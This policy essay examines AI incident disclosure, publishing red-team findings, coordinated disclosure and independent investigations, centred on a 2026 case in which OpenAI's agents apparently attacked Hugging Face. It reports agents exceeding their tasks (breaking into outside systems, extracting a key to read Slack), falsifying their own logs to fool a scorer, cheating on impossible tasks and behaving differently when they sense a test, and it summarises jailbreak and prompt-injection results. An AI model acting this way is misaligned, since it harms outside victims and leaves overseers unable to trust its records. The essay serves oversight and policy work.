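In the cases where publication seems to have worked, outsiders produced the published records. Government inspectors wrote the mine citations and found the violations that OSHA announced in press releases, and independent researchers ran the face-analysis tests. The people under scrutiny had more control over what was recorded in the cases where publication disappointed.

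| Record | Could readers compare companies? | Who controlled what it contained | Who could act on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine citations | Yes | Government inspectors | Investors | Fewer serious injuries |
| OSHA press releases | Roughly, by the size of the fine | Government inspectors | Workers with strong unions | Fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces |
| Face-analysis audit | Yes, on the same photos | Outside researchers | Probably customers and the press | Fewer errors |
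| Surgeons' death rates | Only partly, because patients differed | States, but surgeons chose their patients | Patients and the doctors who referred them | Worse outcomes for sicker patients |
| Minor mine injuries | Not reliably | Mines and their workers | Regulators | Signs of under-reporting |
| Warnings about hacking | No, because the wording was general | The companies | Investors | Less informative warnings |

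Six cases are too few to prove which features mattered, and the researchers tested only one feature directly, when Johnson compared areas with strong and weak unions. But the surgeons' case shows that even accurate figures can mislead people. Deaths are very hard to hide, but surgeons could influence which patients the report cards counted.

### Would it work for frontier developers?

Developers currently write most of their own incident reports, so these are more like surgeons' scores than mine citations. The exceptions are incidents with an outside victim. OpenAI could not have erased Hugging Face's attack log, and Transluce found traces of agents on websites that OpenAI did not control. A company can much more easily leave out a near miss inside its own network.

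Even an honest developer may have false records, because AI agents can fake their own logs, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. Coal mines don't have this problem, because physical hazards can't alter safety records. The tamper-resistant logs that federal agencies recommend would reduce the risk.

Developers are also hard to compare, because they monitor different shares of their agents' work, define incidents differently and replace their models often. Raji and Buolamwini could test a company's new product on the old photos, but outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's July test on a prototype that OpenAI never released.

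Serious incidents are also too rare for a count to show much. Suppose a developer has six serious incidents one year and three the next. Even if the underlying rate stayed at six a year, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 13% fall like the one in mine injuries, a researcher would need roughly 870 incidents before the change and 750 after it, assuming incidents happen independently. The mine study could use thousands of mines, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

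A law that covers every frontier developer would also leave researchers with no other developers to compare them with. Governments could avoid this by phasing in the duty, for example by choosing at random which developers must publish their near misses in the first year. With so few companies, researchers would have to study something more frequent than serious incidents, such as alerts and how quickly staff respond to them.

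Some members of the public, such as investors and workers, could act on developers' records, but their power varies. Investors could put pressure on Anthropic if it lists its shares, as they apparently did on mine owners. General warnings might weaken that pressure. A study cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Workers could also use the information, but Johnson's results suggest that they need bargaining power first, and no frontier developer has recognised a union.

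Regulators and courts have more power. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after the October 2023 accident, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure itself. The two can be hard to separate, because journalists can only press a company about failures they know about.

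### What developers changed in 2026

In the most encouraging example from 2026, Anthropic began a review two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, and that review uncovered Anthropic's own break-ins. This resembles Johnson's finding that workplaces improve after bad publicity about a neighbour. The evidence that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review is mainly the timing, but a two-day gap makes coincidence seem unlikely.

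Publication is harder to credit for changes at the company that had the incident. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests a week before it told the public about the break-ins, so it was responding to what it had found. OpenAI moved to shut down the prototype's family of models at about the time it announced its role in the attack. The dates are too close together to tell whether the announcement prompted the decision, but OpenAI would probably have made it anyway.

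Anthropic's second, much larger search is slightly better evidence that publication makes companies safer, because it came after the company had published its first three incidents. Publicity may have prompted the wider search, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and the company may have looked harder because it had discovered that its earlier monitoring had failed.

The Reuters story about the German wiki had a clearer effect. OpenAI's promise to publish rules on disclosure was plainly a response to it, but promising to report incidents doesn't prevent them. Only timing links the story to OpenAI's warning to Australia about the Medicare portal.

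Google's lifelong ban on criticism comes closer to a proper comparison between private and public pressure, because Andreas Kirsch first complained privately. His complaint had no visible result. Google softened the clause soon after he and Sofia Liguori made it public, though it may already have been planning to. The change affects what staff can say about safety rather than how Google's models behave.

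None of the well-documented cases shows a developer cutting its testing or reporting because an earlier disclosure had gone badly, but OpenAI's record gives some reason to worry. If its unnamed employees are right, the company was keeping quiet about the wiki around the time it published its long report on Hugging Face. In that case, publicity about one incident did not persuade OpenAI to disclose a similar one. The publicity may have made executives more reluctant, though nobody outside the company can know.

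A developer that cut back on monitoring or testing would be hard to catch. It could save fewer logs, raise the threshold for an alert or stop running the tests that embarrassed it, and outsiders would see only fewer incidents. They also couldn't assume that a cancelled test was evasion, since Anthropic was right to stop its tests in July.

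## Whether red-team findings can be published safely

Developers can publish the parts of a red-team finding that matter most to the public without explaining how to repeat the attack. This takes more care than publishing most incident records, because an incident is usually over, while a weakness found by red-teamers may still be unfixed. An incident can also expose an unfixed weakness, though, such as the flaw in JFrog's server software that OpenAI reported in July 2026.

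Some red-team findings also concern weapons or cyberattacks, which makes them information hazards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced this term in a 2011 paper, distinguished several kinds. A "data hazard" is a specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An "idea hazard" is a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help. An "attention hazard" arises when someone points out the importance of information that is already public. Even a vague announcement can therefore carry some risk, though usually far less than a set of instructions.

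### Four levels of detail

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels and must never reveal the endings. A red-teamer finds a way to make it name the murderer. The library could publish any of four levels of detail:

| Level | What the library would publish | Who gains | What a spoiler-hunter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Testers made the chatbot reveal endings | Readers, who learn that the safeguard isn't perfect | Encouragement to look for the weakness |
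| Severity and frequency | It named the murderer in 12 of 200 attempts | Readers and managers, who can decide whether to keep using it | An idea of how long to keep trying |
| General type | It fails in long conversations | Other libraries, which can test their own chatbots | Much less to search through |
| Working method | The exact messages | The chatbot's developer, and researchers who want to check the fix | Everything they need |

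Disclosing that a model has a weakness rarely tells people anything new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) "endemic" to AI models.

The public learns much more from the severity and frequency of failures, but only if the developer also explains how many attempts an attacker gets. A developer could truthfully advertise a chatbot that fails 6% of the time as 94% secure, but if each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 71% chance of success (1 − 0.94²⁰).

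The Astra card includes one example of red-team findings published fairly safely. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A business could use these figures when deciding whether to let an agent make payments, while an attacker learns little except which model is easier to attack.

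The working method is the hardest level of detail to publish safely, especially for weapons. A red-teamer who gets a model to help with a biological weapon has both the messages that got past the safeguards and the model's answer, and both are dangerous. The developer can make the messages useless by fixing the model, but the answer stays dangerous for as long as the biology is correct, so there may never be a safe time to release it. In biology, publishing only the general type of finding can also be risky, because an expert might need only a hint.

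AI is also making it easier to turn a general description into a working method. In a test called ExploitBench, models were given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, they received the code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, but no working attack. Astra got full marks even at the lowest effort setting tested. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. But Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws that became public after its training data ended. Security researchers have long published descriptions and fixes on the assumption that turning them into an attack takes skill, which is becoming less true.

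Biologists have already tried to publish a dangerous finding without its method. In December 2011 an American government advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers, and both journals published them in full. One obstacle to the original plan was that nobody had a workable way to send the omitted methods to the public-health scientists who needed them. A developer that withholds the method behind a red-team finding faces a similar problem if other developers need it to protect their own models.

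### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's experts had given the model a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, without any hints, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It broke into a version of the browser with weaker protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12.

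OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, and says it promptly told the makers. In a separate set of 22 hacking challenges, Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI withheld the names of the software in these challenges too, because nearly all of them used flaws that were not yet public. The case for redaction here is strong because disclosure would have put users of other companies' products at risk, and the public can judge how capable Astra is without the names.

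OpenAI was also fairly open about biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent Astra requests it should refuse. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six got an answer, though SecureBio has pointed out that such answers can vary a lot in how risky they are. OpenAI did not publish the three attack scenarios it uses to test its biological safeguards, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It cited information hazards but showed the scenarios to selected outsiders for feedback.

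The card has much less detail about jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that its automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and that it put fixes in place. It also reports that one part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing on powerful chips, but it does not say how many jailbreaks it found, how serious they were or how long the fixes took.

OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, and they found none that met its criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to get Astra to do things OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI judged its severity partly by how much of the model's ability remained. These criteria sensibly exclude trivial tricks, but the testers may have found jailbreaks that didn't meet them. OpenAI could have informed readers better, without helping attackers, by reporting how many jailbreaks fell short and why.

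Publishing test results can also draw attackers' attention to an older model. OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of hostile prompts, without the extra safeguards its products normally have. On the most serious biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison is unfair to the older model because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But an attacker who reads these results learns which model to try first, so they are safest to publish if the older model's other safeguards are strong.

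Some details are worth withholding even though they aren't dangerous. OpenAI keeps one set of 60 biology questions private partly so that future models can't learn the answers in training. It can still publish the scores and the level at which a score becomes worrying. On a virology test, for example, Astra scored about 56%, well above the 31% that OpenAI treats as strong expert performance. This disclosure is better than OpenAI's for an earlier model, o1-preview. Transformer reported an independent analyst's complaint that the published tests didn't show whether that model met OpenAI's definition of high risk.

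### From the internal report to the summary

The OpenAI safety group and leaders who approved Astra's release received an internal Safeguards Report, which contains information that could help attackers. The public system card summarizes that report, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the whole card to seven points.

Those seven points omit an important result. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra carried out malicious actions against targets outside the task, such as trying to insert harmful code into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The Institute warned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and might behave differently in a real one.

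In the overview, OpenAI instead highlights that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". This may well be true, since it only compares the two models. But OpenAI can't have left the Institute's result out of the overview for fear of helping attackers, because it published that result in the card. Most likely, it was writing a short summary and chose mostly favourable points. It did include one clearly unfavourable point, that monitoring software has more trouble detecting misbehaviour by Astra than by its predecessor.

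### Anthropic's cards and an unreleased model

Anthropic released one model in two forms in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have different levels of safeguards, and Fable, which is for general use, has additional ones that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak for Fable is more valuable as a result, because it may unlock abilities that Anthropic meant to restrict. That is a good reason to withhold the jailbreak method, but not to hide how often Fable's safeguards fail.

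Anthropic also plans a risk report every three to six months that covers its security controls and safeguards as well as its models. Unlike a system card, the report can include test results for a model that never goes on sale.

If a company publishes detailed results only when it releases a model, the models that do worst in its tests may get the least public documentation. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The public learned this largely from the press, without the kind of figures that OpenAI had published for the earlier model.

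The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards AI developers up to 100 points for what they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't simply measure growing secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The Frontier Model Forum's members scored in the middle.

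The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies' overall safety practices. Its winter 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and the other companies grades in the D range. Both scorecards came out before Astra. They also score companies on what they publish and do, so readers can't tell from a low score whether a particular omission was justified.

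### How software companies disclose flaws

Security researchers have a well-established way to publish dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline. The finder publishes the details when the maker releases a fix or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing details so users can install the update.

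The deadline stops a maker from putting off the fix forever. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that public disclosure made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks jumped when a company fixed a flaw that the public hadn't known about, presumably because the fix showed attackers where to look. Astra's ExploitBench score suggests that AI could make this worse.

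Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each flaw about a week after reporting it, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra's discoveries, withholding the product names and giving no date for releasing them. Withholding the names is defensible, because naming a product might encourage attackers to aim capable AI models at it. Publishing a deadline would have carried less risk and would have let outsiders check later whether OpenAI met it.

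### Where this fails for AI models

Coordinated disclosure works well when an AI model finds a flaw in ordinary software. It works less well when the weakness is in the model:

| Finding | Who can fix it | When the details become safe |
|---|---|---|
| A model finds a flaw in someone's software | The software's maker | Soon after users install the fix |
| A red-teamer gets past a model's safeguards | The model's developer, often only partly | Unclear, because a variation may still work |
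| A model gives useful help with a weapon | The developer can stop the model from helping, but the information stays true | Possibly never |

A software maker can often correct a few lines of code and show that the old attack no longer works. Training a model to refuse a particular jailbreak may not stop a slightly different version. OpenAI retested Astra on known jailbreaks and systematic variations of them, and none produced a successful attack on its hacking benchmark, but when it searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks. It is hard to set a disclosure deadline when neither the finder nor the developer can tell whether the problem is fixed.

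In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. In their account, OpenAI could easily block the prompt, but this would not fix the underlying weakness, because ChatGPT would still have memorised the text and somebody might find another way to extract it. Publishing was still useful, because it warned other developers about memorisation and gave researchers a way to study it.

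Models from different companies can also share a weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed attacks on freely available models and then tried them on commercial ones. Many worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though few worked on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attacks before publishing. If they had told only OpenAI and published once it had a fix, they would have exposed Google's users.

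People who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to protect. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and a person who wants the unsafe version can keep it. For these models, waiting 90 days to publish findings may achieve little.

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement partly solves the problem of shared weaknesses, because members can exchange jailbreaks and use them to build red-team tests and training data that closes known gaps. But the Forum describes no deadline for telling the public, so the agreement covers only the private stage of coordinated disclosure.

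### A proposal for reporting flaws in AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), sets out a broader system. The writers include specialists in software security, machine learning and law. They argue that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lags far behind software security, and they propose three changes:

1. Researchers would use a standard report, with details such as the version of the system, how to reproduce the flaw and how serious and common it is. They would also follow agreed rules while testing.
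2. Developers would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
3. A shared system would pass reports to everyone a flaw may affect, including other developers whose models have the same weakness.

The standard report would make the four levels of detail easier to manage, because severity and frequency would have entries separate from the instructions for reproducing the flaw. An office that received the reports could publish some entries immediately and withhold others. It could also count how many developers had the same weakness, which no single developer can do.

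The legal protection matters because outside researchers may break a company's terms of use just by testing its safeguards. Without that protection, the people most likely to contradict a system card risk losing their accounts or being sued. The contract red-teamers described earlier have permission to test but usually can't publish their findings.

The proposed reporting system would carry a greater risk of hacking than others because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models. Whoever ran it would also have to decide who counts as affected. Sending a jailbreak to every company that builds on a vulnerable model could reveal it to thousands of people, one of whom might leak it. The simplest solution is to tell most companies the general type of jailbreak and give the working method only to those that can fix the model, but some smaller companies would then be unable to test their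 own products properly.

### Hazard or embarrassment

Critics of redaction worry that developers will call any bad result an information hazard. The term is broad enough to allow this, since Bostrom's list includes an "embarrassment hazard", the risk that true information will damage someone's reputation. Developers also have the most to gain from keeping severe findings secret, and these are often the ones that could help an attacker. California requires no outside check on redactions, so a company could hide a failure this way and readers might never know.

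The Astra card is some evidence against the strongest version of this worry. OpenAI published the Institute's simulated attacks and the decline in monitoring. It also described four cases in which Astra overstepped during simulated coding work at the company. In one, Astra was asked to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Such cases were rare (the monitoring software flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks as this serious) but embarrassing, and publishing them doesn't help anyone attack the company.

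OpenAI also published an outside tester's doubts about a favourable result, which a company that wanted only good publicity would have left out. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra and saw little misbehaviour. Apollo said this was not substantial evidence about how well the model is aligned, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

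However, readers can't see the findings that OpenAI left out, so a frank card doesn't prove that the redactions were fair. The simplest way to judge a redaction is to ask what an attacker could do with the missing detail. A product name or a prompt might help, but the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the date of a fix would rarely help much. A developer that withholds those as well should have to explain why.

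Another useful sign is whether a developer discloses consistently. OpenAI reported that four outside organisations found no qualifying jailbreaks, but it didn't say how many its own searches found. A developer that publishes the count when it is zero can't easily argue that publishing counts is dangerous. OpenAI wasn't necessarily hiding something. Its automated searches may have produced many near-identical attacks that are hard to count, though it could have explained that.

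A justified redaction should have an end date where possible. Once a maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, there's much less reason to hide the product's name. A developer could list its redactions with a review date for each, except those that may always be dangerous. It should also record changes to published results. OpenAI's dated log in the Astra card, for example, shows that it removed a comparison chart on 9 September "to reduce confusion". Anyone who kept the original can check whether that was a fair reason.

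The most convincing evidence would come from comparing many findings at once. Suppose reviewers see all 100 findings from a developer's red-team tests, including those it withheld. One group rates how much each would help an attacker, and another rates how embarrassing it is, without knowing which ones the developer published. The results might look like this:

| | Embarrassing findings withheld | Other findings withheld |
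|---|---|---|
| High risk of helping attackers | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Low risk of helping attackers | 15 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

In these invented results, the developer rightly withholds nearly all the dangerous findings, whether or not they embarrass it. Among the harmless findings, it withholds half of those that embarrass it but only a tenth of the rest, a gap that safety can't explain. Under an honest policy, the shares within each row would be similar, apart from chance.

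The reviewers would need the unredacted records and would have to rate findings whose danger experts often disagree about. They could also miss findings that the developer never wrote down. Still, the comparison would test the developer's whole pattern of redaction, which is hard to do by disputing one missing paragraph at a time.

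## Whether independent investigators can stand in for the public

Reviewers who can read a developer's unredacted records could check its redactions and also investigate incidents, publishing their conclusions while keeping the dangerous details private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this compromise. Some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so Anthropic plans to show it to outsiders and have them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

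The public can rely on independent investigators only if the investigators see a complete record, can publish unfavorable findings and can ask the important questions. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best test so far. They got most of the records they needed, but the terms of the investigation kept them from pursuing several of the most important questions.

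### The records OpenAI shared

OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice in August, partly because they had raised questions about the data.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method could easily miss agents that had used the message board for something else. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board during the attack and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

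METR then tested whether the set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

Other investigators could use the same check to catch a company that withholds records. If OpenAI had left out the agents behind 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 messages would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one of theirs (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If it had left out the agents behind 1%, the chance would have been 63%. But OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, so a dishonest company could pass the check by removing messages along with their transcripts. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

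The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could request more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. AI agents did much of the investigators' reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. One agent summarised how an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

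### What the investigators added

OpenAI's first statement named two models but gave little idea of the scale of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted METR's count with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive.

The investigators also learned more about the faked logs. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the successful fakes that METR found were small tests, and in the cases it saw, the agents wanted to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer rather than people. A regulator deciding whether the breach met California's deception category would need to know this, and OpenAI could use it in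 its defence.

OpenAI asked the investigators to add one question, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, and they found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This finding is somewhat convenient for OpenAI because it partly attributes the misbehaviour to a flawed test. But METR also reported that agents knew the attack was outside their task, so the test's flaws don't excuse them.

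### What they agreed not to examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal server that day, but METR could not check this under the terms of the investigation. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one earlier transcript.

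Mission Local criticised this window because OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The two August reports support the criticism. METR learned from OpenAI's researchers that the models had tended to set up message boards since at least May, though this doesn't show when anyone noticed. According to OpenAI's own account, its staff noticed in late May. The window also excluded the week after it closed, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

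The agreement excluded these subjects as well:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had got into its systems
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its fixes
- whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

METR had included the last three in its proposal for such investigations, which it published just before the agreement. According to The Decoder, one of the proposal's central questions was the effect of training.

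METR could answer many of the questions about the agents that Arnold and Llerena compiled in July, but these limits kept it from answering their questions about OpenAI, such as how the company detected the breach and whether it had secured the test. OpenAI answered these itself. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not vouch for it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company also engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI rather than reporting to the public. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local that the outside report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

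Nobody could tell from METR's report whether the breach was an isolated failure or part of a wider pattern. That question now looks especially important. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and some of the 80 may be minor.

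METR acknowledged that a tough investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt its good faith. But any investigator who depends on developers' invitations has to consider how its findings will affect future ones.

### How transport investigators work

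In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for "NTSB-level access" instead. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It differs from METR in three ways.

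The board can investigate a crash without the airline's permission. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, and its staff can inspect the relevant equipment and records, so the airline can't exclude the six weeks before the crash from the investigation.

The board identifies a probable cause and recommends changes, but leaves penalties and compensation to regulators and courts. Federal law keeps the board's final reports out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can still use its investigators' factual findings. Companies therefore have less reason to fight the board's conclusions, but they can still be sued.

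Finally, the board decides what to publish. It normally releases a report and a file of the factual evidence. If it needs to reveal a trade secret to protect health or safety, it generally has to let the company comment first, but the company has no veto. The board does not release cockpit audio, but it publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. A similar rule would suit an AI model's chain of thought. Under such a rule, METR rather than OpenAI would have decided which extracts readers needed.

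The board still depends on the people it investigates. It usually invites the airline, the manufacturers and often the pilots' union to help gather facts, because they know the equipment. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis. A union at an AI developer could help investigators in the same way without having the right to read every incident record.

The board can investigate much more widely than METR did. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the person supervising the car had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and supervised its operators badly, and it criticised the company's safety culture. METR had agreed to leave out findings of this kind.

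The board took 20 months to reach those conclusions, while METR published four weeks after its agreement with OpenAI. Developers might train several new models in 20 months, so an investigator of AI developers would need to release findings before finishing its investigation, as the board does with its preliminary reports.

Two other differences are harder to fix. People generally notice a plane crash, but a break-in by an AI agent may be recorded only in a log that no one reads, so an AI board would need incident reports before it could investigate. It would also lack a counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can turn crash investigators' recommendations into binding rules, so AI developers could ignore the board's advice.

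### GovAI's recommendations, applied to the breach

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes to make some of this compulsory. Zaheed Kara wrote the policy brief for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, and published it on 18 September 2026. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
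3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

The first two would have made the most difference before the attack. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in late May, and a rule that covered near misses in training and testing could have required a report then. But the people who handled the later warnings did not grasp the danger, so OpenAI might have reported nothing until it opened a security incident on 5 July. Under a 72-hour deadline, like the one in New York's law, that report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack. OpenAI had restarted its evaluations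 by then.

An official who read the report might have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and OpenAI might then have connected the behaviour to the sighting in May. The official might also have filed the report without acting on it. Reporting probably wouldn't have stopped the attack unless someone outside the company could also keep the tests paused. An outsider checking OpenAI's fixes could have asked what the agents had done with their access, as well as how they had got it.

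A shared warning would have helped other developers too. If Anthropic had received an anonymous warning on 8 July and reacted as quickly as it did to OpenAI's announcement, it could have found its break-ins about two weeks sooner, though too late to prevent the earliest ones.

The preservation rule would have saved the messages on an earlier board. OpenAI says it erased them on 6 July when it replaced the internal server with a fresh copy, so METR could not read what agents had written there before the tests restarted. OpenAI attested that METR was not missing any critical steps, but nobody outside the company can check this. OpenAI was right to fix the server quickly, but it could have copied the messages first.

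Better attribution would have helped after the attack. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. If the agents' traffic had carried a reliable identifier, the two companies could have discovered this several days earlier. An agent could try to remove the identifier to avoid detection, so developers would also need to keep records of their agents' connections, which victims could ask them to search.

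An independent investigation required by law would have changed the scope most. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified European authorities about the breach, but European rules don't require an outside investigation, and OpenAI still chose which dates outsiders could examine. An investigator with legal powers could have started in May and followed the agents until OpenAI shut them down.

The safe harbour is the hardest recommendation to judge. A safe harbour might have encouraged OpenAI to report its earlier problems, but a broad one could have made it harder for California to sue. A narrower one, modelled on aviation's rules, would have covered the message board but not the attack.

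### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers could also bring outsiders into the company before anything goes wrong. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the breach, because it arose earlier in development. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, which supports this argument.

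Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that the companies had not yet settled who would pay the evaluators, what the evaluators could see and how they would report. California's SB 53 doesn't require audits. Illinois law does, but every outside investigation described here took place because a developer agreed to it.

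By early December, both companies had started or announced several projects. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models,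 will help monitor training. Apollo's work can't finish before mid-March 2027, so it is too early to judge what this programme will reveal.

The agreements differ in how much control the company keeps:

| | METR and Redwood on the breach | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on the questions | METR chooses its methods and criteria, according to Anthropic | The two sides agree on the claims, models and periods | The board |
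| Who decides what to publish? | METR, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information | METR, according to Anthropic | Apollo, but OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | The board |
| Can staff speak to the investigators? | Nine researchers did | Anthropic promises employee-like access | Only approved staff, unless OpenAI agrees to others | Yes, and the board can compel them |

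### Who pays, and who is independent

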